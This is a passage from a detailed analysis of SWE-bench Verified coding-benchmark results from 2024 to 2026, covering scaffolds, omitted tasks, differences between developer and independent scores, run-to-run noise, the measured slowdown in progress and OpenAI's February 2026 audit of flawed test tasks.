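OpenAI ran o3 four times on each task and reported the mean, which makes the estimate steadier without raising it. With Agentless, OpenAI had earlier given a model five tries per task and averaged only those that produced a patch. This could raise the score, because a model that produced one correct patch and nothing on the other four tries got full credit.

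Agentless also selects among patches. Anthropic describes it as generating 40 candidates and rejecting those that break existing tests. If OpenAI's default settings did something similar in August 2024, selection had already raised GPT-4o's score to some extent by the time it reached 33.2%, and the rise in single-attempt scores since then would be slightly larger than the published figures show.

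### What mini-SWE-agent revealed about the models

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The model replies with one shell command, the program runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its patch. The scaffold has no file editor, search tool or planning tool. If the output is longer than 10,000 characters, the model sees only the beginning and the end. A run stops after 250 steps or $3.

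The 100 lines cover only the part of the program that runs this loop. The whole package has about 9,000 lines, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). The prompt also recommends that the model read the relevant files, reproduce the bug, fix it, run the script again and test unusual cases. These steps give the model some of the structure that earlier scaffolds built into their code.

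Still, the result gives an estimate of how much of the rise came from the models. The record rose 39.5 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to Sonnet 4's 72.7%. GPT-4o's score came from the best of the scaffolds OpenAI tried. With only the bare loop, Sonnet 4 scores 65.0%, which is 31.8 points higher than GPT-4o. About four-fifths of the rise therefore remains even when the older model has the better scaffold.

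Anthropic's own scores give a higher estimate. With its simple scaffold, they rose from 33.4% for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.7% for Sonnet 4, almost exactly the same rise as in the overall record. The scaffold barely changed, apart from a planning tool that Anthropic added for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then dropped. Repairs to the test environment may have raised scores a little. If Anthropic got the 11 faulty tasks running by May 2025, those tasks could account for up to 2.2 of the 10.4 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.

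The scaffold still mattered. Sonnet 4 scored 65% in mini-SWE-agent and 72.7% in Anthropic's scaffold, a gap too large to be due to chance. The 250-step limit probably doesn't explain it, because Sonnet 4's score stopped rising well before that point. Sonnet 4 may have done better with the file editor in Anthropic's scaffold because Anthropic had trained it to use one.

But adding more tools did not help much. Bloop got its best result, 71%, after removing its custom tools and leaving Sonnet 4 with little more than the shell and the editor. By 2025 the models could do much of what developers had once programmed into scaffolds, such as finding the right files and checking a fix. Later models also scored well in a bare loop like mini-SWE-agent, where Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026.

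In these comparisons, everything that the scaffold doesn't explain counts as the models' contribution, including both better programming and anything the models remembered about the tasks from training.

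## August 2025: GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 tasks

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a SWE-bench Verified score of 74.9% and called it state of the art. The nearest rival was Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1, at 74.5%. OpenAI left 23 of the 500 tasks out of GPT-5's score because their reference solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure" (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). If a task's reference solution fails on a company's machines, a model's failure on that task doesn't show that the model's solution is wrong.

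OpenAI had also scored its earlier model o3 on 477 tasks, so comparing GPT-5's 74.9% with o3's 69.1% was fair in that respect. But the prompts differed, as GPT-5 received a short one that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, which OpenAI had found didn't help o3. Comparing GPT-5 with Anthropic's models was less fair, because Anthropic now ran all 500 tasks.

### What the 23 missing tasks were worth

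A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 solved tasks. If GPT-5 would have failed all 23 of the others, its score on the full benchmark would be 357.3/500, or 71.5%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 380.3/500, or 76.1%. (No whole number of tasks gives 74.9% of 477, since 357 rounds to 74.8% and 358 to 75.1%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs, as it did with o3.)

One critic, whom Mowshowitz (2025) names only as Graham, took the lower bound as GPT-5's score, which put it below Claude Sonnet 4's 72.7%. Mowshowitz objects in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that counting all 23 tasks as failures is "maximally uncharitable" and seems invalid. It is invalid as an estimate of GPT-5's ability, but Anthropic had applied the same rule to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, when it counted 11 tasks as failures in the headline score because they didn't run.

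Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) listed scores on all 500 tasks, with GPT-5 at 72.8% and the new GPT-5.1 at 76.3%. GPT-5's 72.8% is 364 tasks, about seven more than the 357 from August. If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477 tasks both times, it solved only about 30% of the 23 that OpenAI had left out. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate runs and the prompts may have differed.

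The omitted tasks came disproportionately from some projects. OpenAI's list includes 7 of the benchmark's 34 tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib and 3 of the 10 from pylint, a tool that checks code for errors. It includes only 2 of the 231 from Django and none of the 75 from sympy, going by Willison's project totals. Matplotlib tasks had been especially hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 23 omitted tasks may have been harder than average. Some may also have kept failing in November for technical reasons.

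On all 500 tasks, GPT-5 was level with Sonnet 4 and 1.7 points behind Opus 4.1. It led in August only because its score left out 23 tasks, although a lead of 0.4 points meant little anyway. The omission also made OpenAI's own progress look smaller, since GPT-5.1's headline score is 1.4 points above GPT-5's but the gap on all 500 tasks is 3.5 points. In February 2026, OpenAI still used the 74.9% as its starting point when it described the slowdown.

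### Why omissions usually matter less

Leaving out tasks was common. OpenAI used 477 tasks, Anthropic used 489 for two of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores, and Epoch AI uses 484 in its independent runs. Some of the 16 tasks Epoch AI excludes have tests that need network access, and others need conflicting versions of software packages.

The number of omitted tasks limits how much omitting them can change a score. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500, so the most a score could change is 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of these. The real effect is much smaller. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks in the SWE-bench team's own run, and Epoch AI calculates that it would have scored 59.8% without the 16. At least one model in the team's runs had solved 11 of them, so most are ordinary tasks that don't work on Epoch AI's machines.

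GPT-5's 2.1-point drop is much larger than this 0.1. OpenAI left out more tasks, GPT-5 apparently did badly on them, and the two runs may have differed in other ways. A reader who sees only "477 tasks" can't tell whether the omission changed the score a little or a lot, but can work out that 23 missing tasks out of 500 can change it by at most 4.6 points.

### The same models in other hands

Three organisations tested GPT-5 independently that August and ranked it differently. Mowshowitz reports that Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 63% and GPT-5 at 59%. The SWE-bench team, using its minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, found GPT-5 about as good as Sonnet 4 and worse than Opus 4. Vals AI put GPT-5 first among the models it had tested, 3.8 points ahead of Sonnet 4.

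Part of the disagreement comes from how much GPT-5 reasoned before acting, which users can set. Epoch AI and the SWE-bench team ran it at medium effort, while OpenAI reported its score at high effort. Mowshowitz estimated that high effort would have raised Epoch AI's figure to about 61%, still far below 74.9%.

Epoch AI's set-up was also holding scores down. Its result for Opus 4.1 was 11.5 points lower than Anthropic's. In February 2026, Epoch AI raised its scores by replacing its scaffold, software environments and token limits. The improvements included a better shell, text editor and tool for applying patches, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.1 scored 68% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%, about eight and six points below OpenAI's figures.

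The SWE-bench team ran the leading models again in the same month, using the same prompt in mini-SWE-agent for all of them. Vals AI had also switched to mini-SWE-agent by then. The table compares these results with the developers' own scores. The developers' scores for the models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company MiniMax come from There's An AI For That, a website that collects such scores.

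| Model | Developer's score | SWE-bench team | Vals AI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | – | 69.8% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 76.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 78.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | – | 76.4% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | 74.2% | – |

The developers' scores are 2.6 to 8.3 points higher than the independent ones, except for Gemini 3 Pro, where Google's and Vals AI's figures are almost the same. Claude Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 4.7 points in the developers' scores but tied with it in Vals AI's runs.

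A higher score from the developer isn't evidence of cheating, because a company can fit the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning to its own model. Customers may use the model in much the same way. Independent testers use one set-up for every model, which makes the comparison fairer but may suit some models badly. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that, on that harder benchmark, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.4's score by 4 points but GPT-5's by 25.

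A model doesn't always score higher in its developer's own scaffold, though. Vals AI ran GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, in three scaffolds. The model scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in one from the start-up Factory. The Codex runs took under two minutes per task on average and the mini-SWE-agent runs about seven, so the Codex score may be lower because the runs stopped earlier.

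The two independent columns with the most entries are the SWE-bench team's February results and Vals AI's list. Both organisations used mini-SWE-agent on the same 500 tasks, yet their scores for the ten models they share differ by 2.1 points on average and by as much as 3.4. Opus 4.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 1.2 points in the SWE-bench team's results but trails it by 1.8 in Vals AI's.

Some of this comes from settings. The SWE-bench team ran most of these models at high reasoning effort, while Vals AI generally keeps each provider's defaults. The scaffold version can also matter. According to SWE-bench, version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them through tool calls. Scores can also differ by two or three points with the same setup.

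### Luck, limits and machines

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They combined three openly available models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

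Mistral's Devstral 2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% in the simpler scaffold at its recommended temperature. Single runs ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A company that published only its best run would report a score 1.5 points above the model's average.

Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model give the same output every time. The SWE-bench team used that setting for its earlier runs where the model allowed it. In the experiment it did not reduce the variation, and Devstral 2's standard deviation was 1.6 points. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing at the same time, and this can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. After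 that, the model read different files, saw different output and might produce a different fix.

These small differences decide many tasks. Devstral 2 solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% every time, so its result on about 27% of the tasks depended on the run. The total score varies much less than the results on single tasks, because good and bad luck on different tasks mostly cancel out. *SWE-agent* (2024) found the same pattern with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, where six runs all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, though the model solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

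The best models of late 2025 probably vary less from run to run, since they solve more of the tasks every time. Companies can also reduce the variation by averaging several runs. According to Keenable, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on the benchmark 25 times. Averaging that many runs would cut a standard deviation of 1.1 points to about 0.2, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the set-up. With a changed prompt, Opus 4.6 scored 81.42% instead of 80.8%, a gain about as large as the gap between many adjacent models on the leaderboard.

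Limits on time and length affect scores only if they stop runs that would have succeeded. GPT-5 gained little after about 30 steps in mini-SWE-agent, so the 250-step limit barely lowered its score. Epoch AI now allows each attempt two million tokens, not counting text the model has already processed, and finds that only runs stuck in a loop reach the limit.

A time limit on single commands could do more harm. In its August 2025 runs, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command that took longer than 60 seconds. On a slow or overloaded machine, a test run that normally takes 50 seconds would exceed that limit, and the model would have to continue without the result. The same could happen during grading if the grader has a time limit. Vals AI's August 2025 report states the size of its machines and its limit of 150 steps, but OpenAI's release posts for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 state neither.

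Evidence from another benchmark suggests that such faults can be large but affect most models similarly. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line work. Some arose because outside software had changed since the benchmark's release. After repairs, the scores of 19 systems rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96). This is reassuring for a leaderboard on which one organisation runs every model, but it doesn't help in comparing scores from different companies, because each has its own faults and repairs.

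### How large a gap has to be

If one organisation runs two models once each in the same scaffold, luck alone might give each score a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.6 points. The gap between the scores must then exceed 1.96 × √2 times that, or 3.0 to 4.4 points, to be statistically significant. The 3.5 points from Wang's paired comparisons falls within this range.

Comparisons between scores from two different companies need a wider margin, which can be estimated from the table. Vals AI tests all the models the same way, so the developer's score minus Vals AI's shows roughly how much each model gained from its developer's set-up. For the six models, the gains are 6.5, 4.2, 4.5, 2.6, −0.2 and 6.0 points. Their standard deviation is about 2.5 points, which includes random variation in both scores. The margin for the gap between two such models is therefore 1.96 × √2 × 2.5, or about 7 points.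 If two companies' published scores differ by less than that, they don't show which model would score higher under equal conditions.

Six models are a small sample, and four of them come from two companies. Seven points may also be too low. The Chinese company Alibaba reported 80.4% for its Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026, while Vals AI measured 68.8%, a gap of 11.6 points.

By this rule, GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Opus 4.1 was too small to be meaningful, and even a 4-point lead would have been. The 23 omitted tasks can still affect whether a gap passes the test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, which was 6.0 points above GPT-5's 74.9%, too small a gap to pass. But it was 8.1 points above GPT-5's 72.8% on all 500 tasks, which is enough. Vals AI's uniform runs support the view that Opus 4.5 was meaningfully ahead, since it beat GPT-5 by 7.4 points in them.

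## November 2025 to February 2026: from GPT-5.1's 76.3% to GPT-5.2's 80%

Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% remained the best headline score for the rest of the winter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a new flagship model between December 2025 and February 2026, and the three models scored between 80.0% and 80.8%.

| Release | Model | Score | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | High |
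| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | High |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | No thinking budget |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | Extra high |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Maximum |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | High |

GPT-5.1 (76.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (76.2%) both scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September with a score of 77.2%. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) presented Gemini 3 Pro's score as a large improvement on Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro.

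GPT-5.2 never held the record either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) calls 80% "our new high", but its charts show the harder SWE-bench Pro instead. Press coverage could still give the impression that GPT-5.2 led. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* has a table comparing it with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which it beat by almost four points, but not with Opus 4.5. In practice GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were tied, since Opus 4.5's lead of 0.9 points amounts to four or five tasks.

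Anthropic's two scores are the most precise in the table because the company averaged five runs for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Even at maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 was therefore at most about 1.5 points better than Opus 4.5 on these tasks.

### The step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

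OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher, which means it solved 18 or 19 more tasks. The number of failed tasks fell by 16%, from about 118 to 100.

The statistical evidence for the improvement is modest. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.763 × 0.237 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points.

The gap is then 1.4 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With the smaller standard error of 1.8 points from Wang's paired comparisons, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, just above the threshold.

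Vals AI and Epoch AI each ran both models in their own set-up and found GPT-5.2 about six points ahead, a larger gap than OpenAI reported. The improvement was almost certainly real, but some of the gain in OpenAI's figures may come from extra reasoning, because GPT-5.2 had a new "xhigh" effort setting and GPT-5.1's highest setting was "high".

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to confirm such a step, using a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, each model needs about 35/d² runs, where d is the true gap in points. A gap of 3.7 points needs three runs per model. The 0.9-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would need 44, and the 0.1-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about 3,500.

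### Measuring the slowdown

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that progress had slowed, with the best score rising 6.0 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. In the year before that, scores had risen 41.7 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to GPT-5's 74.9%. The monthly gain fell from about 3.5 points to 1.0.

Percentages exaggerate a slowdown of this kind, because a model at 75% has only 125 tasks left to solve. A fairer measure is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as one from 90% to 93%, since both multiply the ratio by about 1.5. If the ratio grew by the same factor every month, the log-odds would rise in a straight line.

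In log-odds, the scores were −0.70 for GPT-4o, 1.09 for GPT-5 and 1.44 for Opus 4.5. They rose by 1.79 in twelve months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or 0.15 a month, and by 0.35 in six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, or 0.06 a month. The pace fell by more than half, so the slowdown wasn't only an effect of scores getting closer to 100%.

The result depends on which scores and dates mark the beginning and end:

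| Period | Scores | Months | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 33.2% to 74.9% | 12 | 0.15 |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | 49.0% to 74.9% | 9.5 | 0.12 |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 49.0% to 72.7% | 7 | 0.15 |
| May to November 2025 | 72.7% to 80.9% | 6.1 | 0.08 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 6 | 0.06 |
| The same, with GPT-5 on all 500 tasks | 72.8% to 80.9% | 6 | 0.08 |
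| August to November 2025 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| The same, with GPT-5 on all 500 tasks | 72.8% to 80.9% | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 80.9% to 80.9% | 3 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's 33.2% is a low starting point because other systems had already passed it when OpenAI published the benchmark. Measuring from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 instead lowers the earlier pace to 0.12.

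The end date matters more. Anthropic reached 80.9% on 24 November, less than four months after GPT-5's release. The pace was 0.10 a month up to that day, not much below the earlier 0.12, and zero for the next three months. OpenAI's figure averages the two periods. Still, measured from Claude Sonnet 4's release in May 2025, the pace roughly halved well before the record stopped rising.

Testing GPT-5 on 477 tasks instead of all 500 has little effect on the pace of the record. GPT-5 scored only 72.8% on all 500, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on the full set in the same month, and starting from that score still gives 0.06 a month. The choice of GPT-5 score matters more for OpenAI's own progress. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the pace was 0.07 a month using GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 tasks, and 0.10 using its 72.8% on all 500.

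The scores may also not be precise enough for this. Comparing developers' scores with those from Vals AI suggested that each company's set-up moves its score by around 2.5 points in either direction. If so, the difference between 0.15 and 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.04 and is barely statistically significant.

In February 2026, three months without a record was also too short a time to tell whether the standstill would last. The best score for a released model had hardly moved between October 2024 and February 2025 either, until Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by about 13 points.

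Log-odds assume that a perfect solver could reach 100%. If broken tasks put the ceiling at c, the natural replacement is ln(p/(c − p)), which treats c as the top of the scale. With a ceiling of 90%, the lower end of Brand and Denain's estimate, the pace falls from 0.18 in the first period to 0.10 in the second. With a ceiling of 83.5%, the pace is 0.21 in both periods, so there is no slowdown. The ceiling would be close to 83.5% if every task OpenAI judged flawed in its February audit were impossible.

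### Progress on other coding tests

If the models had stopped improving at programming, their scores on other coding benchmarks should have levelled off too. The next table compares each company's model with its successor, with the change in log-odds in brackets. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on the command line. The Gemini figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and the Claude figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6.

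| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% to 80.0% (+0.22) | 76.2% to 80.6% (+0.26) | 80.9% to 80.8% (0.00) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.8% to 55.6% (+0.19) | 43.3% to 54.2% (+0.44) | – |
| SWE-Lancer | 69.7% to 74.6% (+0.24) | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 56.9% to 68.5% (+0.50) | 59.8% to 65.4% (+0.24) |

GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 by about as much on SWE-bench Verified as on the other two coding tests. For these two models, there is no sign that better programming had stopped raising Verified scores. The comparison isn't very precise, because OpenAI left out 40 of SWE-Lancer's 237 tasks and the gain on the remaining 197 comes to about ten tasks.

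Gemini's step looks different. Google's model improved on Verified, but it improved considerably more on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

The contrast is sharpest between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did not improve on Verified, but it did on Terminal-Bench and on OpenRCA, which tests whether a model can find the cause of failures in banking, telecom and shopping systems. It fully solved 117 of 335 OpenRCA cases, up from 90. Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, puts Sonnet 4.5 at 148, Opus 4.5 at 152 and Opus 4.6 at 156. In Anthropic's figures, the first four-point rise came with a gain of 3.7 points on Verified, and the second came with none.

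So the two models that started near 76% made ordinary progress while the one that started near 81% made none, as one would expect if something made the last fifth of the benchmark unusually hard. But the only evidence of a standstill at the top is the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and outside testers disagree about it. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists Opus 4.6 at 79% and Opus 4.5 at 77%, and Vals AI also found a gain of about two points, but the SWE-bench team scored Opus 4.6 slightly lower than Opus 4.5.

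METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was still growing. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, which it judged to be in line with the existing trend. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest so far.

These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model solved about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours, an odd pattern that suggests a lot of noise.

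### Possible causes of the plateau

OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the limits of the models or from the dataset. Akhtar and colleagues add evaluation noise and a lack of sensitivity in the benchmark as possible causes. The companies may also have been trying less hard to raise this score.

#### Limits of the models

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the remaining failures. At 80.9%, Opus 4.5 failed about 95 of the 500 tasks. Reviewers had estimated that only 45 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, so at least 50 of the failures were on shorter tasks. That seems strange for a model that can complete nearly five-hour tasks half the time.

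According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 completes tasks of only 27 minutes 80% of the time, about the same length as for older models. Half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour. A score of about 80% is therefore roughly what one would expect if a model still fails one in five half-hour tasks, although METR's tasks and time estimates, which the 27-minute figure is based on, are not directly comparable with the benchmark's. On this reading, models were getting better at long tasks, of which the benchmark has few, without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

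Asking the model to take more care made little difference. Opus 4.6 reached 81.4%, the highest score of the period, using a changed prompt with instructions to use tools more than 100 times, write tests before the fix, find the root cause and attend to every edge case. The change gained about three tasks, so haste that a prompt can correct can't have been the main reason for the remaining failures.

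#### Broken tasks

Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, are invalid. If Opus 4.5 failed all of them, they made up between a quarter and half of its failures. Invalid tasks were probably a large part of the problem, but on this estimate 45 to 70 failures still need another explanation.

The leading models' scores are close together, which is consistent with the models facing a common obstacle. The scores of Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, even though they come from three companies using different scaffolds. Part of this agreement may be coincidence, because the scores differ more when one organisation tests all four models. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 at 74%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76%, Opus 4.5 at 77% and Opus 4.6 at 79%.

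Even a list of tasks that every leading model fails wouldn't show which ones are impossible, since models also fail tasks that are just very hard. Someone has to read each task and its tests to decide whether a correct solution could pass, which OpenAI set out to do in its audit.

#### Chance and lack of resolution

Anthropic's averages are too precise for luck to explain the level of the scores. But single runs vary too much by chance to show slow progress, such as an improvement of one point every three months.

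By February 2026 the benchmark could no longer rank the best models. The best scores from the top five developers, including 80.2% for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, were within 0.9 points of one another. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.99 for these five scores, or 0.88 if all 500 tasks count in full. Both values indicate high or very high saturation, so the conclusion no longer depends on how the index counts tasks.

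Weaker models scored nearly as high. In the SWE-bench team's run that month, which Willison describes, Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.8%, one point below Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.0%.

#### Other goals

OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as a model for "professional knowledge work". VentureBeat reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, stressed spreadsheets, presentations and long documents at the press briefing. Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, recommended SWE-bench Pro over Verified, calling it harder and more resistant to contamination.

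The results fit these priorities. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, log-odds increased by about 0.2 on the three coding tests, by 0.4 on FrontierMath's research-level mathematics problems, and by 1.7 on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, where the score rose from 17.6% to 52.9%.

Anthropic worked partly on reducing cost. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model, at medium effort, matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Opus 4.5 also cost only two-thirds more per token than Sonnet 4.5, whereas Opus 4 had cost five times as much as Sonnet 4. Verified counts only solved tasks, so its scores don't reflect these savings. Anthropic's later announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, led with Terminal-Bench, office work and finding details in very long texts.

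A change of priorities can explain why scores rose more slowly, but it only weakly explains why they stopped rising. All three companies still advertised better programming, and Opus 4.6 improved on other software tests.

It also affected which scores the public could see. OpenAI's strongest coding model that February was GPT-5.3-Codex. Google DeepMind's comparison table lists it at 56.8% on SWE-bench Pro, 1.2 points above GPT-5.2, but has no SWE-bench Verified score for it.

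## February 2026: OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. To explain the slowdown, it had investigated whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures, and it blamed the dataset. Software engineers working for the company had found faults in more than half of the tasks they reviewed, and there were signs that leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. OpenAI concluded that a higher score no longer meant a model was better at real software development. It recommended using a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until it had built new tests of its own.

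Two OpenAI employees discussed the decision the same day on the Latent Space podcast, in an episode titled *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on the team that builds evaluations for OpenAI's strongest models, called the benchmark "effectively saturated and also highly contaminated". Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who had worked on the benchmark in 2024, thought it had been a strong test and still usefully measured whether a model can fix a small issue from its description. But with scores at 80%, Glaese no longer trusted further gains, because they might only show that a model had guessed "how to name a specific function".

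### How the audit worked

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, twice as many as in 2024. If any of them reported a fault, another team checked it.

Watkins believed that the reviewers could also see the models' attempted solutions, which makes faults much easier to find. A reviewer can see which requirement a failed solution missed and check whether the task mentioned it, whereas a reviewer who has only the test must imagine which other solutions it might reject.

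OpenAI published the results as percentages, which convert to whole numbers of tasks:

| Result | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

In the summary of its announcement, OpenAI blames the flaws in the 82 tasks on tests that reject working solutions. In the fuller account, it is more cautious, attributing the flaws to the tests, the description or both, and says they make a task "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve.

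### A narrow test and a wide test

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of how other programs are organised. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable should hold. If the code marks a variable "a" as text, the user wants the diagram to show "a : String".

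The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden tests import it by name. If a model's solution has no function of that name in the expected file, Python reports an import error and runs none of the tests in the test file, so the solution fails even if it draws the diagrams correctly.

Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, but this task remained, and three reviewers approved it in 2024. It may not be quite impossible, because the test imports get_annotation from the same file as the function get_visibility, and a model could guess the name by analogy. OpenAI accepts that some models might.

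The example of a wide test is sympy-18199, which concerns sympy's nthroot_mod function. Given a, n and p, the function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reports that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the answers should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 are both divisible by 17.

The developer's pull request fixed this issue and two others, and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the model receives the text of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described but failed the tests for the other two issues.

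Both faults come from using pull requests for a purpose their developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a later post about SWE-bench Pro, explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. They have no reason to make those tests accept every other correct solution.

### The implied ceiling of 83.6%

If a solver who had not seen the answers could pass none of the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would be

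(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The record of 80.9% was 2.7 points, or about 13 tasks, below 83.6%. On this reading, scores levelled off because there was almost nothing left to gain.

But another of OpenAI's findings complicates this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI doesn't say whether all 31 are among the 82, but they probably are. In that case, GPT-5.2's score of 80.0% breaks down as follows:

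| | Flawed tasks | All other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 31 | 369 | 400 |
| Failed | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Total | 82 | 418 | 500 |

About half of GPT-5.2's failures were on tasks that the audit's reviewers had either cleared or not examined.

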